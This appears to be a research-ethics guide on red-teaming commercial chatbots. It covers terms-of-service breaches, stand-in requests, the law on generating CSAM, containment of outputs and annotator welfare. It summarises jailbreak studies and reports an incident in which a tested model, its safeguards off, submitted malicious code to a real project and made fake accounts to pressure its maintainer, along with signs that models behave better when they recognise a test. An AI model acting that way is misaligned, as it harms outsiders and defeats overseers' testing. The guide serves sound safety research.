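One argument for breaking the terms is that testing could protect people whom a chatbot's dangerous answers might hurt. If researchers could test only with a company's consent, the company could choose its own examiners. Longpre and colleagues mention that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. The harm to the company may also be small, since a research team pays for its requests and sends very few compared with the public.

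People already accept some tests that the tested party would refuse. In the United States, civil-rights groups send testers who pose as rental applicants to see whether landlords treat Black and white applicants differently. The tests would be useless if landlords could opt out. The comparison with red-teaming is helpful but imperfect, because housing discrimination is illegal and much of the harmful text a chatbot might write is legal.

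One objection to such testing is that the company has refused consent and the researchers have promised to follow its rules. Research ethics normally treats a refusal as final. But that norm exists mainly to protect people's bodies, privacy and freedom, and a company that sells a chatbot to the public has a weaker claim to prevent others from examining its product's behaviour. Users also cannot negotiate the terms, so their promise is less morally binding than one they had negotiated. This reply seems right for testing the chatbot's outputs, but it does not justify reading other customers' conversations or experimenting on the company's employees.

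It may also be unfair to use the company's resources for an investigation it never requested. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to get around its protections. A reviewer who spends the afternoon on the team's invented requests about self-harm has less time for a real person in danger. If the team warned the company in advance, the company could treat the team's accounts differently, and the results would then no longer show what the public receives. A reasonable compromise is to leave a dated description of the study with the university's security office, which can confirm that the study is real if the company asks. The team should also keep the number of requests low.

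Companies worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak would not qualify. This test deals with the legal problem better than the practical one, because the company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do. Having universities vouch for researchers in advance would help the company decide.

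The risk to junior staff is harder to address. A professor may lose little if a company closes their account, while a doctoral student could lose access to a model needed for a thesis. A student on a visa may reasonably fear even an unfounded accusation of hacking. Senior researchers can reduce the risk by running the unapproved tests themselves, and the university can agree in writing to pay for any legal defence. If the university will not do so, the team should not ask a student to take part.

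Breaking a developer's terms of service can be ethical when the results matter to the public, the developer offers no workable alternative, and the researchers keep the harm small. These reasons do not justify using a stolen account or inventing a new identity after a ban, and they are weak if the researchers never asked for permission.

### A procedure for deciding

The team should try the options in this order and move to the next only if it cannot answer its research question with the current one. It can also abandon the study at any point.

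1. **Ask for permission.** The team writes to each developer, describes the categories of harm, the number of requests and the dates, and explains that it will publish whatever it finds. It should get the answer in writing and should not treat silence as consent. Permission that gives the company a veto over the results may not be worth having.
2. **Use a research program.** OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an undated page that still refers to GPT-3, lists red-teaming among the topics for its Researcher Access Program. The program offers subsidised access, and OpenAI contacts only successful applicants. The team must confirm that acceptance lifts the ban on safety testing, because cheaper access does not necessarily do so.
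3. **Test a licensed or local model.** Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could run them locally without risking an account. Microsoft's exception may also allow a team to test OpenAI's models through Microsoft's service. Neither option shows exactly how ChatGPT behaves for the public, but either may be enough to study an attack method.
4. **Proceed without permission.** The team does this only after taking legal advice and recording its justification. The record should identify the terms it expects to break, explain why the earlier options failed, estimate the harm and name the people who bear the risk. It should also state what would make the team stop.

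Some special programs cover only certain kinds of research. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A team studying hate speech would need a different arrangement.

Researchers may hesitate to ask for permission because a refusal would make any later breach look more deliberate. This is a real risk, particularly in the UK, where the offence depends on what the person knew. But the policies are already explicit, so a team that has read them can hardly claim ignorance, and if it doesn't ask, it loses the chance of getting permission. SpaceXSI now asks for "official written consent", which gives researchers a clearer idea of what to request than the "official blessing" in xAI's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy*.

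Legal advice has to cover the place where the developer's terms send disputes and the places where each member of the team will be working. Davidson and colleagues note that xAI's terms sent disputes to Texas, while DeepSeek's sent them to Hangzhou in China. The lawyer also needs to know whether any request could produce material that is illegal to create, since a company's permission does not make creating it lawful.

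### The hypothetical study

Suppose the team writes to all four developers two months before it plans to start. The first gives written permission. The second admits the team to a research program and waives the relevant terms. The third never replies, and the fourth refuses.

While it waits, the team tries its five phrasings on a downloaded model. Two never do better than the plain request. They might still work on a commercial chatbot, so the team keeps all five for the two developers that have agreed, and sends each chatbot the planned 3,000 requests.

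The team can reasonably justify a smaller test of the third chatbot. It picks 150 of the 600 requests at random and uses only the three most promising phrasings, which gives 450 outputs. The margin of error for each phrasing grows from about 4 percentage points to about 8. The team can still detect a large difference between this chatbot and the first two by comparing their responses to the same 150 requests. A senior researcher sends the requests, and the team stops if the company objects.

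The fourth developer's refusal should carry more weight than the third's silence, because the company has considered this study and said no. If the team mainly wants to know whether phrasing affects compliance, it can find out by testing the other three chatbots and should leave the fourth out. The team can report the refusal in its paper, which makes it a little harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by saying no.

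Credible reports that the fourth chatbot was giving dangerous advice to people in crisis could change the decision. The team could then send 60 plainly worded requests about self-harm, without the attack phrasings meant to defeat the safeguards. This would still break the terms, but it would show what a distressed person might receive. Sixty requests would be enough to tell a rare failure from a common one.

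Even with those 60 requests, the whole study would produce 6,510 outputs instead of 12,000, so the annotators would have much less to read. The team should state in the paper which developers agreed, which terms it broke and why it thought the breach was justified.

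## Limiting harmful material and protecting third parties and platforms

Cutting the hypothetical study from 12,000 outputs to 6,510 reduces the amount of harmful text, but one accurate set of weapons instructions can be more dangerous than a thousand insults. The team also has to decide what each output may contain, who can read it, and whether a chatbot's actions could affect people outside the study. It needs to make most of these decisions before sending any requests.

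### Choosing what to generate

A stand-in is a harmless request that tests the same weakness as a dangerous one. Researchers often use stand-ins to study whether image generators could produce child sexual abuse material. Some developers try to prevent this by removing pictures of children or of nudity from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested that defence without making illegal images by requesting pictures of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for nudity. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that image generators in that study could still produce such pictures after the researchers had removed 94% of the images of children. In their own experiment, Kale and colleagues trained models on separate pictures of blonde people and of people in glasses. The models then generated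 blonde people in glasses, a combination absent from their training data.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can combine two things that appeared only separately in its training data. They don't show whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request, because drawing glasses is harmless. A team that tests refusals should pick the least dangerous topic that the chatbot does refuse and that still lets the team answer its question. To compare five phrasings, for example, it could request insults instead of help with weapons. Developers often guard the most dangerous topics more heavily, so the team should not assume that a phrasing that works for insults would also work for weapons.

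The team can also cut off an answer before it becomes useful to an attacker, since programming interfaces usually let customers limit the length of each answer. With a limit of about 80 words, an annotator can usually tell whether the chatbot has refused or started to help, and the chatbot doesn't generate most of the technical detail. Some models' hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, so the team should test it on harmless requests first.

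A length limit does little to reduce the harm from hate speech, because the first sentence may contain all of it. The limit also changes what the team measures. A chatbot might start to help but would have refused or written nonsense after the cutoff, and the team would still count the response as a success. The paper should therefore report how often the chatbot starts to help and make no claim about how accurate the full answer would have been.

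Shortening an answer gives less protection once the model has written all of it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) printed part of an answer about making a poison and stopped before the operative steps. This kept the steps from the paper's readers, but the full answer was still in the researchers' files.

Replacing real people with fictional ones is harder in some studies than in others. The researchers who used glasses as a stand-in also wanted to know whether a model could learn to reproduce a particular child, because offenders use models this way. They took photographs from a celebrity child's public social media profiles, believing at the time that posting them publicly showed consent to their being public and that research use was appropriate. In their ethics appendix, they wrote that they would ideally have asked the child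 and a parent, which would probably have meant finding a family that was not famous. A consenting adult would have been a better first choice, though a result for adults might not hold for children.

Text is easier, but an invented name may still belong to a real person. The team should search for each name together with the job and town in the request. The team can also invent groups. In the 1940s the psychologist Eugene Hartley asked American students about three nationalities that did not exist, and many expressed prejudice against all three. A team could use an invented nationality to find out which phrasings get the chatbot to produce harmful content, and keep real groups for the smaller number of requests that measure how the chatbot treats them.

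The team can use the margin-of-error formula to calculate how many requests it needs to estimate a rate, but it needs fewer if the chatbot refuses everything. If none of *n* randomly chosen requests succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 5% after 60 refusals and about 1% after 300.

The hypothetical team could therefore start by testing 60 random requests in all five phrasings, which would produce 300 outputs per chatbot. If two phrasings do no better than the plain request, dropping them for the other 540 requests saves 1,080 outputs per chatbot. A trial this small can miss a modest improvement. Before the trial, the team should write down its rule for dropping a phrasing, because otherwise it may be tempted to keep generating outputs until the numbers look impressive.

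### How instructions change what testers produce

A team's instructions to its red-teamers also affect how much harmful material they produce. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from little more than "make the AI behave badly" to several hundred words of rules and strategies.

They then ran an experiment on five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, and the most detailed named instructions for making a particular poison.

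An AI attacker followed each version to write 100 attacks, which an automated method then refined. Feffer and colleagues tried every attack on five downloadable models and got 20,812 usable results from 22,500 attempts. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
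| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with a definition, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% for low, 16.1% for medium, 17.3% for high |

The effect of adding detail to the instructions depended on the type of harm and the model. On the largest and most heavily guarded of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but 5.3% of the time when they named the poison. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best across all five models.

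The main patterns also appeared when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target. The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about detail. The researchers did not add or remove examples or definitions in the five original sets, so other differences between the sets that had them and the sets that did not may explain part of the result. All the testers were AI systems, and people may respond to instructions differently.

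If the same rates applied to 3,000 outputs from one chatbot, instructions with examples would produce about 220 more harmful outputs than instructions without them. A company looking for flaws may want those extra outputs, but a university team comparing four chatbots may not need them, as long as it uses the same instructions for all four.

Vague instructions leave the choice of topic to the red-teamer. Someone told only to find physical harms might reasonably try chemical weapons. The hypothetical team should define each category and say what its red-teamers must not ask for. It should also describe the instructions in its paper, because readers need them to interpret the success rate.

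### Material the team may not generate

For most harmful text, the team weighs the risk of producing it against the benefit. But the team should leave out child sexual abuse material completely, because producing it can be a serious crime even when the purpose is to make a model safer.

Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, reviewed the law in the United States and in England and Wales in November 2026. US federal law prohibits using AI to create and distribute child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and most states have similar laws. The federal law on possession covers AI-generated images that depict an identifiable real child, that viewers could not distinguish from images of a real child, or that are obscene.

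Some wholly invented images may be legal. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Pfefferkorn (2024) likewise concludes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material. A research team would be reckless to rely on this, because it cannot know in advance whether an image will resemble a real child, and obscenity depends partly on community standards, which a jury would judge afterwards.

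US federal law has no exemption for testers who generate child sexual abuse material. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may generate it to test a model. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national reporting hotline, may hold reported images but may not test models this way. Mai and colleagues list no testing exemption in any state, but Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Arkansas made an exception for adversarial testing in its possession law. Even if Arkansas did, a state exception does not protect testers from federal charges.

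The UK is creating a legal defence for authorised testers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that companies could not test directly for this material without risking prosecution. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Home Secretary to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. But the section does not itself authorise anyone, and Mai and colleagues reported in November that the government was still implementing the defence. It would not protect a British university that started testing now.

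The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* sets out the Home Office's plans for authorising testers. Parliament must approve the regulations before the government can attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, withdraw permission and, if the regulations allow it, have testers fined for breaking the conditions. Such close control seems reasonable, since only a few organisations need to do this work and a mistake could hurt real children.

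A text-only study can still carry legal risk. US child sexual abuse material law covers images, but prosecutors can bring obscenity charges over writing. In England and Wales, possessing an item that contains advice about sexually abusing children is already an offence, and a chatbot's answer could be such an item. Home Office minister David Hanson confirmed in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the government had widened the planned testing defence to cover advice on grooming. The planned defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who have not consented.

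Intimate images of real adults raise similar problems. The main US federal law prohibits sharing them without consent but not creating or possessing them, although some states go further. England and Wales also prohibit creating them. The offences covered by the planned defence include requesting the creation of such an image, so a researcher could break the law even if the model refused.

The law on weapons instructions is less restrictive for researchers. In the UK it is an offence to record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but academic research can count as a reasonable excuse. A team would still have to show that it needed the information for its research.

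Kale and colleagues report that the restrictions on testing for child sexual abuse material lead developers to use stand-ins or avoid such tests, while offenders are free to try anything. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. Because some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, she suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. That would help the companies that can fix the models but leave out independent university teams.

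The hypothetical team should turn off image generation and make no requests that sexualise children, even in fiction. It should also plan for a model producing such material without being asked. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, from an industry group called the Tech Coalition, recommends having reporting procedures in place. The university's lawyers should write these procedures before the study starts, since copying the material to show a colleague could be a further offence and deleting it might destroy evidence. The person who finds the material should stop work, share it with nobody and call the named lawyer.

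### Keeping outputs away from the public

The team needs to know where every copy of an output is. A script may save outputs to a laptop that syncs them to a shared drive, the university's backup system may make a third copy, and the developer may keep its own log. In 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through links and allowed search engines to find. The team should never use a chatbot's sharing feature, even to show an output to a colleague.

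Harmful outputs are easier to protect in one encrypted store than on six annotators' laptops. The annotators can read them through a web page that records who opened what and doesn't offer downloads. This prevents accidental copies, but the team still has to trust annotators not to photograph the screen. Storing successful requests separately from the outputs also helps, because a thief would then need to break into two places to match a working attack with what it produced.

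The team can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every file of outputs. If the files leak, developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. This works only if developers run the search and nobody has deleted the string.

Deleting the outputs reduces the danger of a leak but makes the study harder to check. Universities and funders may also require researchers to keep data for several years. The team can keep the ratings, the length of each answer and a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, but if a dispute arises and the developer still has the answer in its logs, the hash can confirm that the text is the same. The team should agree with the university to delete the most dangerous answers soon after annotators have checked them and to keep the milder ones for the normal period.

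Backups make deletion unreliable. If the team encrypts the most dangerous answers with a separate key, it can destroy that key and make every copy unreadable, including any it has forgotten. This works only if the key is not in the same backup.

Researchers sometimes deliberately expose the public to AI-written text. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI could be by posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their accounts posed as real people, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that they could tailor the argument to that person.

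The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators told users in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. According to the university, an ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

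The researchers argued that the subject was important, that telling people in advance would have spoiled the experiment, and that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The first point is strong, since propagandists will not ask for consent either. But the check did not address the harm of deception. Even a polite and accurate comment deceived people when its supposed author was an invented rape victim, and it may have led some users to discuss painful experiences with a machine. The researchers had also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

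OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum by asking human evaluators to compare the models' arguments with people's, without publishing the models' replies there. Paid evaluators may react differently from someone defending a sincere opinion in public, so the Zurich experiment was more realistic. But a team could recruit volunteers who agree to debate their real opinions without knowing which replies come from AI, and tell them afterwards which ones did. This would keep much of the realism and let people decline to take part.

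The hypothetical team has no reason to post any outputs. If it later wants to know whether the chatbots' hate speech would get past a social network's filters, it should ask the network for a private test system. Posting an output even for a few minutes would expose strangers to it, and the team could not control who copied it.

### Testing models that can act

Encryption cannot contain a model that can send messages, create accounts or change software. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of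 dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

Like those who reviewed the Minnesota researchers' "hypocrite commits", the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. This time the model chose the target, but people had given it the means to reach someone outside the test. Testers who remove a model's safeguards take on more responsibility for containing it, because they are deliberately making it more likely to cause harm.

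The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Written instructions to leave outsiders alone and correct answers to ethics questions are therefore poor protection, so the limits have to be technical.

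The safest design is a closed network containing a copy of the software project, with simulated maintainers and no route to the internet. If the test needs something from outside, researchers can download it in advance or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Allowing a site where anyone can post would let the model reach people outside the test. Someone should watch the test and be able to stop it immediately, and the model should have no passwords or payment details that work outside the network.

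A closed network makes the results harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because they recognised a test, in which case their behaviour in a simulation would be a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. Building more convincing simulations would be a better solution than using the real internet, as would testing on a separate copy of a real project with its maintainers' permission and help. The model would not need to be told about the test.

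If a model does reach someone outside the study, the team should promptly tell that person, list everything the model did and help reverse it. If the team waited until the paper was published, the person would have to deal with malicious code or fake accounts without knowing where they came from.

These precautions can matter even in a study of chatbot text, because many commercial chatbots can search the web, run programs or use a connected email account. If a research team asks for a threatening email while an email account is connected, the chatbot might send it. The team should turn off every tool and connection its research question does not require, and use new accounts with no real contacts.

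### Burdens on the platform

The computing cost is probably the smallest burden. At 500 words each, 3,000 answers come to 1.5 million words, which usually cost between a few dollars and about a hundred through an API. The team pays for this unless it uses free accounts, which would shift the cost to the company. Automated attacks can need far more computing. A program that tries each request up to 20 times could send 60,000 messages to get the same 3,000 results, so the team should limit messages as well as final outputs.

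Employees' time could matter more. If the company's software flags 300 of the 3,000 requests and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the review would take 15 hours, some of it spent reading distressing text. The company might also close the team's accounts and investigate whether they belong to a larger group of attackers.

A false alarm can involve people outside the company. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious harm to others. The following month, it said that if a user under 18 was considering suicide, it would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm seemed imminent. A red-teamer who pretends to be a suicidal 15-year-old could therefore cause the police to search for a child who does not exist. An invented school named after a real town could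 cause a similar search.

Platforms in the United States must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it. Pfefferkorn predicted in 2024 that platforms would report all such material generated by AI, whether or not the Constitution protected it, and overload a system that was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year. Kale and colleagues count more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024 together. A research team would add very few reports to that total, but each one could take an investigator's time away from a real child who needs help.

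The team can reduce false alarms by using invented places, avoiding dates that make a threat seem imminent, and never posing as a child on an ordinary account. A study of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers is important enough to justify asking the developer for a test account that cannot trigger an emergency response. If the developer refuses, the team could describe the teenager in the third person, as a worried friend might, though the chatbot may then respond differently.

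Adding "this is a research test" to each request would prevent some alarms, but it could change the model's answers. After testing, the team can send the company a list of the accounts and dates involved so that it can remove the requests from its abuse statistics and close any investigation.

The team's conversations could affect other users if the company trains its next model on them. The team should opt out of having its data used for training where the service allows it. It should also not use the feedback buttons, because approving a harmful answer could help teach the model to give more of them.

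### A containment checklist for the hypothetical study

The team has replaced the 40 chemical-weapons requests with less dangerous ones, so it still has 600 requests. It lets one senior member stop the study without consulting the others.

| Step | What the team does | When it stops or changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Check the requests | A second person reads all 600 and removes anything that sexualises children, targets a real individual or names a real place as the target of a threat | A lawyer thinks a category may be illegal where any member works |
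| Set up the accounts | Turn off web access, email, running programs, image generation, memory and the use of conversations for training | A chatbot keeps a tool that could contact outsiders |
| Try the length limit | Send 20 harmless requests to each chatbot, then set a limit of about 80 words for topics where detail is dangerous | Annotators cannot distinguish refusal from help |
| Run a trial | Send 60 random requests in each phrasing to the two chatbots whose developers agreed | An answer contains usable dangerous detail despite the limit |
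| Run the rest | Send batches of 100 and read ten answers from each before sending the next | Answers stray into a category the team excluded, the service returns errors or the company objects |
| Store the outputs | Keep one encrypted store, log every visit and give the most dangerous answers a separate key | Anyone finds a copy outside the store |
| Protect the platform | Send no more than 500 messages a day to each chatbot, counting failed attempts | A request triggers an emergency response, in which case the team contacts the company at once |
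| Finish | Send each company the list of accounts and dates, delete the most dangerous answers after checking the ratings and destroy their key | A developer needs an answer to repair a flaw, in which case the team agrees on a new deletion date |

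## Protecting red-teamers and annotators

Encryption and restricted accounts keep harmful outputs away from the public, but the hypothetical team's red-teamers still have to write the requests and its six annotators have to read the answers. These jobs can hurt people in different ways. An annotator may read abuse or encouragement to self-harm for hours, much as a social-media moderator does. A red-teamer also has to imagine what an abuser would want. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teamers who take on the persona of a harasser or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might use against the system, and judge how harmful the result is.

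Many people do both red-teaming and annotation, but the difference between the two jobs affects which protections help. Reading less will help an annotator who finds the volume exhausting, but it may do little for a red-teamer who cannot stop thinking about one request.

### What researchers have measured in red-teamers

In an essay with no original data, Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on how AI red-teaming affects the people who do it. Their example is *AURA* (2024), by Zhang, Amores and colleagues, who surveyed 67 people between June and August 2023 and interviewed 22. All of them moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems for a living. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming.

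Some of these workers described moral injury, lasting distress over having violated one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people write there, then brought that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves.

On average, the survey's 67 respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and they rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. People who spent more hours a week with the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link with hours worked without a break was somewhat stronger (0.43). Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep, and neither correlation shows that the work caused poor sleep.

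These figures mostly describe moderators and data labellers. The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, while most participants overall spent 30 to 40. Zhang and colleagues recruited people through contacts and referrals, so their sample cannot show how common such problems are. Only one of the seven red-teamers they interviewed did no other content work, which makes it hard to tell whether attacking a model or moderating content caused a person's distress. The evidence that attacking a model can cause moral injury therefore consists of a few people's accounts, which are believable and justify precautions that are easy to take, but cannot establish how often it happens.

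### What researchers infer from other jobs

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers face a serious workplace hazard. The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University and one at Microsoft Research, based this argument on comparisons with other jobs rather than new measurements. Like red-teamers, actors play villains, therapists may have to live with their own part in a bad outcome, conflict photographers document suffering, and moderators look at harmful material repeatedly.

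They also cite research on people who take an active part in harm. US veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. This is a weak comparison, because red-teamers don't kill anyone. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer. Participants who gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress, though the response was weaker when the learner communicated only through text. Knowing that no one is being hurt may therefore not fully protect red-teamers from stress, but stress during one session is very different from lasting harm.

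Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote this paper, the essay by Gillespie and colleagues and the AURA study. The paper and the essay both cite AURA as evidence of moral injury among red-teamers, so the three publications should not count as three independent findings.

There is much more research on moderators, and some of it has found high rates of distress. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. On a standard questionnaire, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The figure was 78% for Meta's moderators and 47% for TikTok's, but all of the Meta moderators had left the job, while more than half of the TikTok moderators were still in it. Former moderators reported more distress overall, so the gap may have little to do with the companies. The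 researchers also recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people who are already struggling.

A questionnaire can also give a very different result from a clinical interview. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used both to assess 19 moderators in the United States. Five scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. However, the interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the moderators, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technology-support workers. The groups were small, and the study could not show whether moderation caused the disorders.

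The choice of measure matters even more outside rich countries. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), Gonzalez and Matias started with 1,673 papers and reviewed 143 that had tested psychological measures in related jobs, such as nursing and social work. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt for people who review harmful content, but serious gaps in the evidence that such measures work in the regions where many of these people live. They also distinguish tools for diagnosing a patient from tools for studying a workplace, such as burnout scales. A team that wants to know whether its safeguards work needs workplace tools, and should not treat a high score on them as a diagnosis.

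Rates of harm among moderators could overstate the danger to the hypothetical team's annotators, who will read invented text for a few weeks at most, whereas moderators may spend years watching videos of real people being hurt. But those rates could also understate the danger to red-teamers, who, unlike moderators, have to create the material.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

An early large study of people attacking language models describes much better working conditions. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues report that Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its research models. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Seventeen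 came from another platform, Upwork, and earned $20 an hour.

The researchers asked professionals who manage moderators how to protect the workers. They then warned the workers about the material, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and suggested breaks, walks and a schedule that limited exposure. A separate review task, in which workers read other people's attacks, seemed riskier, so the researchers gave it only to the Upwork group, whom they knew better and could support through a shared chat channel. These workers could preview a conversation and skip it. The researchers paid them for their time because the professionals had warned that quotas add stress.

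Ganguli and colleagues reported that the workers enjoyed the task. Their published figures came from 49 responses by 15 people, who rated ten feelings from 0 to 4 after reviewing conversations. "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24. These averages are reassuring, but they cover only reading other people's attacks, so they cannot show whether making the attacks caused shame. The responses were also sporadic, and anyone who quit because the work was unpleasant probably sent none.

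Exposure was also very uneven. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, which comes to more than 600 each. An average across all the workers could hide a problem among those 50.

Anthropic released 38,961 of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues argued that other researchers could use them to build safety filters and study how models fail, and that few groups could afford to collect such data, since paying the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But somebody could also use the data to train a harmful model or find a weakness in a deployed one, and readers might find the text distressing. The data could also contain personal information, which the researchers tried to filter out. After consulting academics and people at three other companies, they decided the benefits outweighed the risks, but wrote that they had made the decision largely on their own and would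 have preferred to make it in a neutral forum.

One advantage of the release for annotators is that later teams can reuse these attacks without paying anyone to invent them again, although someone will still have to read a new model's responses.

### Pay, consent and bargaining power

Anthropic's workers could choose their topics and stop when they liked, but outsourced moderators often have much less freedom. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators, who described poor pay, expired work permits and wellness programmes that did not help. Someone whose permit or rent depends on the job may agree to read almost anything, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that they felt free to refuse.

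Outsourced workers have also helped to make chatbots safer. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that workers in Kenya labelled text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. Their work was similar to what the six annotators will do.

A recent case in content moderation suggests how little power red-teamers and annotators may have. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that after moderators sued in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation work to Ghana, where conditions were even worse. Abdelkadir and colleagues decided not to recruit moderators at the new site, in case the company was watching them closely. A university that hires six people for a few weeks is a very different employer from Meta, but an agency that supplies annotators can replace one who complains just as easily.

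The law may not protect people who do this work. EU safety law generally does not cover self-employed reviewers, who have to look after their own health even if the client has safety measures, according to OSHwiki, the EU workplace-safety agency's online encyclopedia. Employees of AI companies are in a stronger position, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may still be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment.

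The hypothetical team should hire its annotators directly if it can. If it uses an agency, it should find out how much the workers receive, not just how much the agency charges. The contract should set an hourly rate and cover time spent on training and reading the consent form. It should also name someone outside the team to whom annotators can complain, such as the university's research integrity officer. These duties apply whether or not an ethics board counts the annotators as human subjects.

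High pay can raise an ethical concern because it may tempt people to read material they would otherwise avoid. Paying less is a poor solution, since those people would still need the money. It is better to pay well by the hour and let people skip any item without losing income, so that nobody is paid extra for reading the worst material.

### Safeguards during the study

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) describes protections for annotators that other teams could copy. Its benchmark, ComicJailbreak, tests how 20 models respond to harmful requests placed inside short comics. After an ethics review, the team hired adult annotators, paid them at or above the local hourly rate for skilled work, and showed them examples of each kind of harm. Annotators could skip items or withdraw without penalty. The team also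 limited their daily exposure, offered access to mental-health support, and collected only the personal information it needed to pay them.

Most of these measures are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. It consists mainly of correlations and workers' opinions, and none of the studies above tested a safeguard by giving it to some red-teamers and withholding it from others.

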